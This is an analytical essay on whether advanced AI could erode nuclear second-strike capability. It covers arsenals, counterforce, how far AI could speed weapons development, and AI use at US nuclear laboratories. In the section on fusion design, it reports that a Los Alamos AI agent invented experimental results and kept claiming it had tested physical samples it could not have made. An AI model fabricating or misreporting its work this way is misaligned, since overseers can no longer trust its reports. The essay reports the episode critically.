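# Advanced AI in weapons development and the survival of nuclear deterrents

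## Nuclear deterrence and the forces that survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons, and all of them give high priority to being able to retaliate after a first strike. Progress in artificial intelligence has led some analysts to ask whether a country with much better AI than its rival could take away the rival's ability to retaliate by finding and destroying its missiles, blocking the orders to fire them, or shooting them down after launch.

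Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the stakes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global risks. They argue that as long as deterrence holds, even a very large lead in AI will not let a state dominate its nuclear-armed adversaries. If AI undermined deterrence, they say, the leading state could threaten and coerce the others with little to restrain it.

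AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses. Uplift is how much AI improves someone's ability to make or use a weapon, compared with the other tools they have. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon calls descriptions of superintelligence such as "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder, because nobody can say in advance what such a system would do. If analysts assume it can do anything physics allows, they have already assumed that it can defeat any nuclear arsenal. Fearon finds it more useful to ask what even a superintelligent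 system would struggle to do, which requires knowing the obstacles it would face.

### Retaliation and survival

According to Lalwani, deterrence works when an adversary holds back because it expects to lose too much in pursuing its aims, considers success too uncertain, or expects a penalty that would outweigh any gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the penalty, which deters only if the victim can still impose it after being attacked. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. When two rivals both have it, neither can strike first without being devastated in return.

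The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how well it deters. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that Britain has about 225 warheads, of which about 40 are on the one submarine it keeps at sea. An attack that destroyed everything in port and in storage would eliminate more than 80% of the British stockpile, but it would leave about 40 warheads on a submarine whose position the attacker did not know. Each has a yield of up to 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A far larger arsenal kept at a few known airfields would be easier to eliminate.

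### What each kind of weapon contributes

Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) carry nuclear weapons and usually run on nuclear power. Most analysts regard them as the part of an arsenal most likely to survive a first strike, because the oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats make very little noise. Winter-Levy writes that one boat can carry up to 200 warheads, but American boats normally carry fewer. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, each has 20 missiles with four or five warheads apiece, or 80 to 100 in all. Even at that number, missing a single boat could mean losing dozens of cities. Submarines can also be destabilising, because a missile fired from close to a rival's coast arrives much sooner than one launched from another continent, which makes it useful for striking first.

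A mobile launcher is a vehicle, typically a large truck, that carries and fires a nuclear missile. Its crew can keep it moving and hide it under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China both have road-mobile launchers. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy attributes to how Americans would react to nuclear missiles on their highways.

Silos are hardened underground launch tubes. Their positions are fixed, so a rival can learn them. Concrete and numbers protect them, since an attacker has to assign at least one warhead to each silo. But many modern missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a separate target, and Kristensen and Korda point out that one such missile can threaten up to ten silos. In a crisis, leaders may therefore feel pressure to launch their silo-based missiles before they lose them. Russia and the United States give this as their reason for keeping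 missiles on high alert.

One way to protect silo-based missiles is launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors report an attack, before it lands. This works only if the warning is correct and somebody acts on it in time. China seems to be moving towards this option. The US Department of Defense, whose assessment Kristensen and Korda cite, believes that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes.

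Bombers can take off on warning or scatter to other airfields, and unlike missiles they can turn back, but they are exposed on the ground. In 2025, Ukrainian drone attacks damaged several of Russia's roughly 67 nuclear-capable strategic bombers, leaving about 60, and Russia dispersed many of its bombers to other bases during the year. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it disabled a small part of Russia's nuclear force by purely conventional means.

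The United States and Russia each combine submarines, land-based missiles and bombers in what strategists call a triad. The mixture provides redundancy, because an attacker has to solve several unrelated problems and then act on all the solutions within the same few minutes. For example, a breakthrough in tracking submarines does not help against a bomber in the air, and a method for finding truck-mounted missiles in a forest does not help destroy missiles in silos.

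### Five arsenals compared

States combine these elements in very different ways. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest of the stockpile is in storage and would need some preparation before use.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Land-based missiles | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers |
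|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 intercontinental, all in silos | 14 | 65 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental, in silos and on trucks | 13 | 60 |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 | about 475 intercontinental launchers, silo and mobile, plus 300 of shorter range | 6 | 20 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |
| North Korea | about 60 | none | several types, numbers mostly unknown | none operational | none listed |

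More than half of the deployed American warheads are on submarines. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land than the United States does, including some on mobile launchers. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are carried by submarines, with one always on patrol and another always in overhaul.

China is the hardest case to assess. It now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but it has far fewer warheads and stores most of them apart from the missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda assign about 150 warheads to some 320 new silos. An attacker who could not tell a loaded silo from an empty one would have to hit them all. But separate storage weakens the deterrent, because China could not retaliate with the stored warheads until crews had moved them from a limited number of sites and fitted them to missiles. A surprise attack in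 peacetime would therefore face fewer ready warheads than an attack late in a crisis, after crews had moved the warheads to the launchers.

North Korea has perhaps 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 90. It has tested intercontinental missiles, but there is no public evidence that it has an operational warhead to put on one. South Korea and Japan are well within reach of its shorter-range missiles.

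All of these numbers are estimates, and they are becoming harder to check. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, now describes a world of three nuclear "peers". China is not a peer by warhead count, since even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile. The term makes more sense if it refers to states that can be sure of retaliating.

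### Counterforce, damage limitation and stability

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike, also called a splendid first strike, is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Damage limitation is a more modest aim, in which the attacker accepts that there will be some retaliation and tries to reduce it by destroying as many weapons as possible and perhaps intercepting some of the rest.

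Discussions of AI can easily confuse a first strike that disarms an opponent with one that only limits the damage from its retaliation. Fearon doubts that AGI could give a leader high confidence in a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state, but he accepts that it could reduce the damage to expect in return. A state that cut the retaliation against it from 400 warheads to 40 would have achieved a remarkable military result, but it could still lose its largest cities.

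Partial gains in tracking nuclear forces still matter because they can weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, adds that war can still happen under stable conditions, but only if someone deliberately chooses it. A government that believes its rival can follow its submarines or mobile launchers may be afraid to wait and feel pressure to fire first, even if the rival had no plan to attack.

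According to the same article, how states use AI themselves will depend largely on how confident they are in their ability to launch a second strike. A government that trusts its forces to survive has little reason to take risks such as automating its early-warning systems, but one that fears a strike on its leadership might be more tempted. By the article's own account, it is early to judge this, because there is very little evidence yet on how militaries will bring modern AI into their nuclear systems.

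### Why rivals compete in willingness to run risks

Nuclear weapons upset the assumption that the stronger side wins. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped much of nuclear strategy, argued that a state's ability to devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army made these weapons revolutionary, more than their explosive power did. In earlier wars, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, and so ultimately on its population and economy. A small, poor state facing a determined great power needed an ally.

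Fearon's example of the change is North Korea. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not enabled it to remove the Kim regime or given it any noticeable power to stop the regime's weapons programme.

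Nuclear states still confront each other, but Winter-Levy, drawing on Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes a shift in what decides these contests, from the balance of power to a "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the issue, and will run a higher risk of escalation over it, has the advantage. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which states bid by running risks of nuclear war or, at the extreme, by limited nuclear use. A state that is losing the conventional fighting can keep bidding because it still has its missiles.

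This limits coercion but does not prevent all of it. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, but Washington can demand only so much on matters that Moscow considers vital. The weaker side may well give way on lesser matters. Fearon acknowledges that AI could help a state seize marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent that did not care enough about it to escalate.

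If this reasoning is right, most of what AI might do for a country's power would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Faster growth, better drones and more productive arms factories would make a country stronger, but its rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation. To escape deterrence, a state would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate.

### Three ways to remove a second strike

Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three routes by which a state could do that:

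- **Destroy the forces.** The attacker locates and destroys the rival's entire arsenal in a splendid first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers pose a problem of search, while silos pose mainly a problem of accuracy and numbers.
- **Cut command and communications.** The attacker disables the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people and systems that warn of attack, decide and pass on launch orders. The weapons survive, but no order reaches them.
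- **Intercept the retaliation.** The attacker builds missile defences good enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to get through. Here cost matters as well as engineering, because the rival can respond by building more missiles.

The routes can support one another. As Fearon notes, cutting communications is likely to work only temporarily, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the links were restored. Missile defences that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

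Each route also requires a lot of physical equipment, such as undersea sensors, accurate missiles and interceptors. Even if an AI system produced an excellent design for any of these, the rival's deterrent would be as safe as before until someone had built the equipment in quantity and trained people to operate it. How soon AI could threaten a deterrent therefore depends largely on how much it can shorten the time from an idea to a working force.

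## How AI could shorten the path from a weapon idea to a fielded force

Some analysts expect AI to speed up the development and fielding of weapons so much that a state with a small lead in AI would soon have weapons far ahead of its rivals'. The best-known version of this claim is in *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology routed an Iraqi army of similar size in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military advances into less than a decade, so that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", even over a rival with nuclear weapons.

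The comparison is limited in two ways. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war provides little evidence about whether a technological lead can overcome a nuclear deterrent. The coalition's lead also consisted of equipment its forces already had and knew how to use, such as the F-117 stealth aircraft, which had been in service since 1983.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence in place. The paper's examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance, for instance through sensors that expose submarines or a missile defence that stops retaliation. The Gulf War is evidence that subnuclear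 dominance is possible. No state has held a strategic monopoly since the Soviet Union built a survivable arsenal.

Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, uses "wonder weapon" to mean a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, gives the example of a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. But he also said that the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first.

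### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for such a speed-up. Human research effort, meaning the thinking that goes into research, grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because the work companies get from each unit of computing power grows about 10-fold and their total computing power grows about 2.5-fold. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it rivals that of humans, total research effort would begin to grow far faster than it ever has.

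Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries tend to become harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, a thousand times the higher requirement.

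A large speed-up in weapons development would depend on AI first matching human researchers, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think likely within two decades. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

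MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a century of progress is an average across all fields. They point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas of biology could supply most of that progress even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance. The average is a poor guide to weapons development because a weapon needs every one of its parts to work. If an undersea sensor network needs better software, better batteries and a fleet of ships to lay it, a century of progress in software alone will not be enough to deploy it.

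### What each stage has to wait for

A new weapon starts with research into whether the underlying technology works. AI can read the literature, reanalyse old data and work out which experiments would be most informative. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to planning them well. Somebody would still have to run the experiments. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, adding AI researchers does little to speed up the sequence.

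Design, which turns a working principle into detailed drawings, software and parts lists, seems to be the stage most open to automation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that even simple aerospace systems require expertise in electrical, computer and mechanical engineering. He expects that one engineer could eventually do the work of many by handing most of it to AI agents and keeping only what the agents cannot yet do, such as running experiments or meeting people in person. The designers would still have to wait for the customer to finalize the weapon's requirements.

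Simulation lets designers try thousands of versions without building any. It is most reliable where scientists understand the physics and can check the model against past measurements, as nuclear laboratories do for warheads they no longer test explosively. It is much less reliable for predicting how a weapon would perform in a war that has never happened. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, observes that such forecasts rest on many assumptions and no real test data. He says AI might improve them, but it would be very difficult to tell whether it had.

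Physical testing finds faults that simulation misses. AI can choose the tests, monitor the instruments and analyse the results overnight, and a programme with more money can build more prototypes and test them in parallel. But engineers must still wait for winter to learn whether a sensor works in winter seas, and an endurance test must run for the full period it covers unless they can find a reliable way to accelerate the wear.

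In production, AI can plan the factory, manage suppliers and spot defects early, but it cannot replace machine tools, specialised materials and skilled workers. A shortage of one component can hold up everything else. A disarming strike would require many weapons, so the attacker would have to wait until the last one needed had left the factory.

The final stage is approval and training. AI can draft the safety case and the contracts, and simulators can give crews more practice. But legislators still have to approve the funding, officials have to accept the risk, and commanders have to work out how to use the weapon with their other forces. Crews also need time to learn the weapon and find out where it fails.

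### Adding up the stages

If the stages follow one another, the total time is the sum of each stage's time divided by its speed-up:

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

Here t is how long a stage takes today and s is how many times faster AI makes it. Computer engineers call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

The table uses a hypothetical programme that takes 12 years: three for design (including research and simulation), three for testing, four for production, and two for approval and training. Each row includes the speed-ups from the rows above it.

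| Speed-up | Design | Testing | Production | Approval and training | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Design 10 times faster | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9.3 |
| Testing 2 times faster | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 7.8 |
| Production 4 times faster | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Approval and training 2 times faster | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |

If a weapons programme took 12 years, including three for design, making design ten times faster would shorten the programme by less than a quarter. Making design instantaneous would save only another 0.3 years, and the other stages would still take nine. If approval and training kept taking two years, the whole programme could be at most six times faster, even if every other stage were instantaneous.

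Real programmes are more complicated than the invented one, and some of the differences make AI more useful. When a prototype fails a test, engineers have to redesign it and test it again. If the invented programme failed twice, and each failure added a year of redesign and a year of retesting, designing ten times as fast would save a further 1.8 years. Managers can also overlap the stages, for example by building the factory while testing continues, though they then risk having to rebuild it if a test goes badly. AI would also let a state run many more projects at once, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds even if none finishes much sooner.

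Software could be fielded much sooner because it has almost no production stage. Without the four years of production, the invented programme would take eight years. If AI also made design and testing ten times faster, which is more plausible when most tests run on computers, the programme would take 2.6 years, including two for approval and training. This may be why Mitre chose a cyberattack as his example of a wonder weapon. The same reasoning applies to new software for equipment already in service, such as a better way to analyse data from existing satellites. If AI produces military surprises soon, they will probably come from software.

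The advantage of a faster programme is the lead it gives over a rival. If two states started the same project on the same day, and one needed 7.8 years while the other needed 12, the first would be alone in having the weapon for 4.2 years, which is long enough to matter. But the rival would probably see large construction projects and could start on countermeasures before they were complete. Rendall and colleagues also note the view that espionage could make any such advantage short-lived.

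### What automated factories would change

Production is the longest stage in the invented programme, so factories that needed little human labour could save more time than faster design. In the table, a fourfold speed-up in production saves three years, while a tenfold speed-up in design saves 2.7. Automated factories could also build prototypes quickly, which would shorten testing.

The effect would be larger if factories could build more factories. Today, there are eventually too few people to work with extra machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, machines could extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build new plants, so industry could keep doubling without needing more workers. They call this an industrial explosion. Aschenbrenner assumes something similar when he imagines billions of drones and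 thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

How soon this would matter depends on how much a state can already produce and how quickly that capacity doubles. A state that can build 100 surveillance satellites a year and wants to build 12,800 a year needs seven doublings. That takes seven years if capacity doubles every year, and 21 months if it doubles every three months. Aschenbrenner suggests that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, so satellite factories that grew only as fast would need more than 18 years. To get there sooner, the state would have to divert capacity from other industries, or its satellite factories would have to multiply much faster than the economy.

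The first factories would also be built at roughly today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of such robots in unfamiliar settings to an extremely drunk person's, though they thought robots were improving rapidly. They expect AI to shorten this period by designing the robots and managing the workers who build them. Costs could then fall steeply. The price of solar panels per watt has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. But those gains took nearly five decades, and nobody knows how much AI could shorten that time.

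### How long real programmes take

The average time for the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO expects it to rise further, because several programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates, or have yet to set new delivery dates.

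The Pentagon has tried to speed up acquisition with a "middle tier" route, in which programmes are supposed to produce a prototype or field a system within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and that the nine with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them. A shorter timetable did not help when the technology was not ready. AI might well help to mature technology faster, since that is partly a research problem, but maturing it also takes a good deal of testing.

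Even a programme that makes equipment can fail to deliver anything soldiers can use. In a separate report from June 2026, GAO describes the US Army's attempt to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets for close combat. After three acquisition efforts over eight years, the Army still has no operational capability.

The T-7A, a jet trainer that Boeing and Saab developed for the US Air Force, shows that an aircraft designed quickly can still take years to enter service. The companies designed it using detailed digital models and, by Boeing's account, went from a firm concept to a first flight in 36 months. It first flew in December 2016, and the Air Force chose it in 2018. The Air Force planned to have it ready for operational use in 2024, but by 2023 had moved that date to 2027. Tests had raised doubts about whether smaller pilots could eject safely, the aircraft had been unstable at steep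 angles to the airflow, and the flight-control software needed more work.

The T-7A was a trainer, with no weapons to integrate and no radically new technology. The digital models seem to have helped with the work they were meant for. The delays came later, when people tested the physical aircraft and found problems the models had not resolved. Its designers did not have today's AI, which might have found some of these problems earlier or fixed them faster. But a tool that only sped up the original design would have done little to get the aircraft to student pilots sooner.

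Peacetime programmes may also understate how quickly a weapon can be developed. The Manhattan Project, launched in 1942, produced a usable atomic bomb in three years, even though it needed new science and enormous new factories, because the government gave it priority over almost everything else. A government that believed a decisive advantage was within reach might do the same again. Much of the 12-year average reflects how states choose to run programmes when they are not in a hurry, rather than physical limits.

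### What happens when AI speeds up one part of the work

Biology shows how far AI can speed up a single step. Researchers have used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that, in some ways, this achieved what would have taken millions of researcher-years of experiments. But they list drug development among the fields where slow or expensive experiments will hold back progress.

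Knowing a protein's structure can help chemists design a drug, but someone still has to make the drug and test it on patients, and human trials are hard to speed up. A weapons programme also has slow physical tests, and it may need new factories and trained crews.

The evidence on research is similar, but it is changing quickly. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, the best systems could match human experts on self-contained machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. By 2026, Rendall and colleagues reported that coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering, and they suggest that this may be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development.

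Doing well on set problems is some way from running a research project. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the test problems are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas working researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. This evidence also concerns AI research, where most experiments run on computers, so it does not show that AI can run a flight-test campaign. Progress in AI research could still help weapons research indirectly by making AI more capable.

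### Whether organisations are the real limit

Fearon thinks the main obstacle to new military capability is getting large numbers of people to change what they do. If AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to turn it into factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions". The armed forces would then face thousands more decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things, know things others do not, and are often unsure of the costs.

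He also argues that no intelligence could overcome some of these difficulties. Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows that no rule for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Even a superintelligent adviser could not find such a rule. This is correct, but governments routinely settle disputes between their armed services by giving someone the authority to decide. The theorem means that some services will be unhappy with the outcome, and it does not determine how long the decision takes.

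Pimpale takes the opposing view, arguing that much of what makes weapons programmes slow and expensive is intellectual work, and that AI could do most of this work without any progress in robotics. He includes systems integration, legal and compliance work, quality engineering and much of production planning. Defence contractors also have to hire from a limited pool of people with security clearances, but a government could clear an AI system once and run as many copies as it liked. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

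His figures suggest a tenfold cost reduction would be hard. He examined the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work made up 21% to 22%. Production and related costs made up the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI eliminated every cost except production, total costs would fall by a factor of about two at one company and three at the other. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

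Pimpale answers that the price of purchased parts includes a lot of hidden engineering labour. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers development and qualification tests, whose cost is spread over few sales. Large savings are therefore more plausible for specialised electronics than for fuel, metal and test flights. Both companies are also young and spend heavily on development, so their accounts probably overstate how much AI could save on a weapon already in mass production.

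Lower costs would not shorten a programme to the same degree. A compliance team might take up a small share of the budget but delay a programme by a year, so automating its paperwork would save a lot of time but little money. A long endurance test might also cost little and still take a year. Pimpale's argument is strongest for delays caused by too few qualified people doing too much work, and weaker where a programme is waiting for a physical process or for someone with authority to make a decision.

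Fearon suggests that AI's most important military benefits may go to whichever state learns to use it to make its defence industry radically more efficient than any other. That would require political and organisational changes as well as good AI, and the state with the best models might not be the one that manages those changes. A determined government could impose many of them by decree. Cutting back on testing as well would be riskier, because its forces might then discover the remaining faults during an attack on a nuclear-armed rival.

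## AI in government nuclear weapons laboratories and military programmes

The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories design and maintain American nuclear warheads for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency of the Department of Energy. Most of their weapons research is secret, but they publish many papers on fusion experiments, which draw on related physics and similar computer methods. These papers are the best public evidence of what AI does for a state that already has a nuclear weapons programme.

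### Why the laboratories depend on simulation

The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Its warheads are ageing and engineers continue to replace parts, so the laboratories have to judge without such a test whether the weapons would still work. They rely on computer simulations, records of more than 1,000 past tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

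The most detailed simulations can take hours or days on some of the world's largest supercomputers. Scientists usually also want to know what happens if a part is slightly out of shape or a measurement is slightly wrong, which can take thousands or even millions of runs.

A surrogate model, also called an emulator, avoids the need to run a slow simulation for every new input. Researchers run the full simulation many times with different inputs, then train a neural network to predict the results directly from the inputs. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a fusion code that takes about five minutes per run and an emulator that takes about two microseconds, roughly 150 million times faster. A million consecutive runs would take about nine and a half years with the full code and about two seconds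 with the emulator.

Training the emulator typically takes about 3,000 runs of the full code, or 250 hours if they are done one after another, so it saves time only when scientists need many more runs than that. The emulator also reproduces any errors in the full code, which only measurements from real experiments can reveal. It becomes unreliable for designs very different from those in its training data.

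### Predicting fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires 192 lasers at a tiny target to compress the fusion fuel inside. On 5 December 2022, it achieved ignition for the first time, meaning that the fusion reactions released more energy (3.15 megajoules) than the lasers had delivered (2.05 megajoules).

Livermore researchers had used a learned model to estimate the chance of success for the first inertial confinement fusion experiment to ignite. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The team trained a surrogate for the full simulation code on about 30,000 simulations, then used it to work out which imperfections in the target or the laser would best explain the results of earlier shots. This took about a million evaluations, far too many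 for the full code. Several of the earlier shots had repeated the same design, so the team could estimate how much results varied between repeats.

To apply this to the new design, they ran a few dozen fresh simulations and used them to adjust the surrogate. They then calculated how the design would perform under the same range of imperfections, and took the share of outcomes above the ignition threshold as the probability of ignition.

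Published accounts disagree about that probability. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, puts it above 70% and describes this as a prediction made before the experiment. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2%, and Kustowski and colleagues give 48%. Later changes to the model's physics raised the figure from about 50% to about 70%, according to an interview with Kelli Humbird, a co-author of the *Science* paper, in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. This probably explains the disagreement, and would mean that Livermore's leaders saw a figure close to 50% a few days before the shot.

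A single success is also weak evidence about which figure was better. Ignition was only about 1.5 times as likely under a model that gave it a 74% chance, the number Gizmodo reports, as under one that gave it 50%. The energy forecast was a harder test. The team expected two to three times the 2021 record of 1.35 megajoules, or about 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules, and the result fell inside that range. Humbird cautioned soon after the first success that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots at the same laser energy also matched their predictions.

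According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, human designers led by Annie Kritcher used conventional simulations to help choose the changes that led to the winning design, and the machine-learning team then assessed how well it would cope with imperfections. That assessment is still valuable because the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

Later experiments showed how much depends on manufacturing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes in its annual report a record shot in April 2025 that released 8.6 megajoules, using a design that had earlier produced 5 megajoules. The laboratory attributes the improvement of about 70% to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery.

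### What AI agents have done in fusion design

Los Alamos and Livermore have both built AI agents, which use language models to plan work and run software, and tried them on fusion design. In *URSA*, Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) asked the Los Alamos agent to find the target with the highest simulated output. It got close to the best design in fewer than ten simulation runs. Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing which design to try next, needed 47 runs in its best trial and 65 in another.

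If each run took a day, the agent would have saved more than five weeks. But the test used a fairly simple simulation and only a few trials. The researchers also gave the agent a published paper on the subject and told it roughly what output it should be able to reach, while the statistical method started from random designs. A human specialist who had read the same paper might also have needed few runs, so the result is better evidence of the value of background knowledge than of how AI compares with an experienced designer.

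The agent also made things up. When the researchers asked it to identify useful alloys, it claimed to have made and tested physical samples, and it kept claiming this after they told it that it could not do this. On another occasion, the agent noted that its connection to the fusion code was faulty, then invented a set of results and a best design. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the agent's actions that does not depend on the language model. Someone has to check that record, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

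Shachar and colleagues at Livermore, with co-authors at the other two laboratories, built a system that automates more of the routine work. A user describes a goal in plain English, and AI agents set up the simulations, run them on a supercomputer, train an emulator, study its plots and choose what to try next. In one demonstration, the agents tried nine rounds of 20 designs each, and every design in the last round passed the threshold for simulated ignition.

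Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a more traditional optimisation method would also have succeeded. They see the agent system's advantage as flexibility, since a designer can change the goal or discuss the results with it. They expect it to save people time but do not report how much. The paper covers only simulations and lists calibration and validation against real experiments as future work, although Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, on its website, calls its use of agents to "automate and accelerate" fusion experiments a milestone.

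A lack of specialist knowledge may be another limit. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), a Los Alamos paper on fusion questions, warns that a model can do well on general science tests and still fail on problems that need a specialist's integrated knowledge. Looking up relevant documents helped the smaller of the models tested.

### OpenAI's models on a classified computer

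Ordinary commercial AI services are of limited use to weapons designers because they cannot send secret data to a company's servers. One solution is to install the model on a government-controlled computer. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to do this on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The deal also gave researchers at Livermore and Sandia access, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

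The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network later that year. By 28 August 2025 the machine was running o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory listed studies of ageing plutonium and protection against biological threats among Venado's planned uses. It also said that staff across the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications.

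None of this shows how much the models helped. The announcement quotes Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, saying that "what once took years could happen in months", but it gives no example of how long a task took with and without the models. The move does show that the laboratories thought a general-purpose model useful enough to put on a secure machine, where it can work with data that outside researchers will never see. Any large gains there might stay secret for some time.

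### The Genesis Mission

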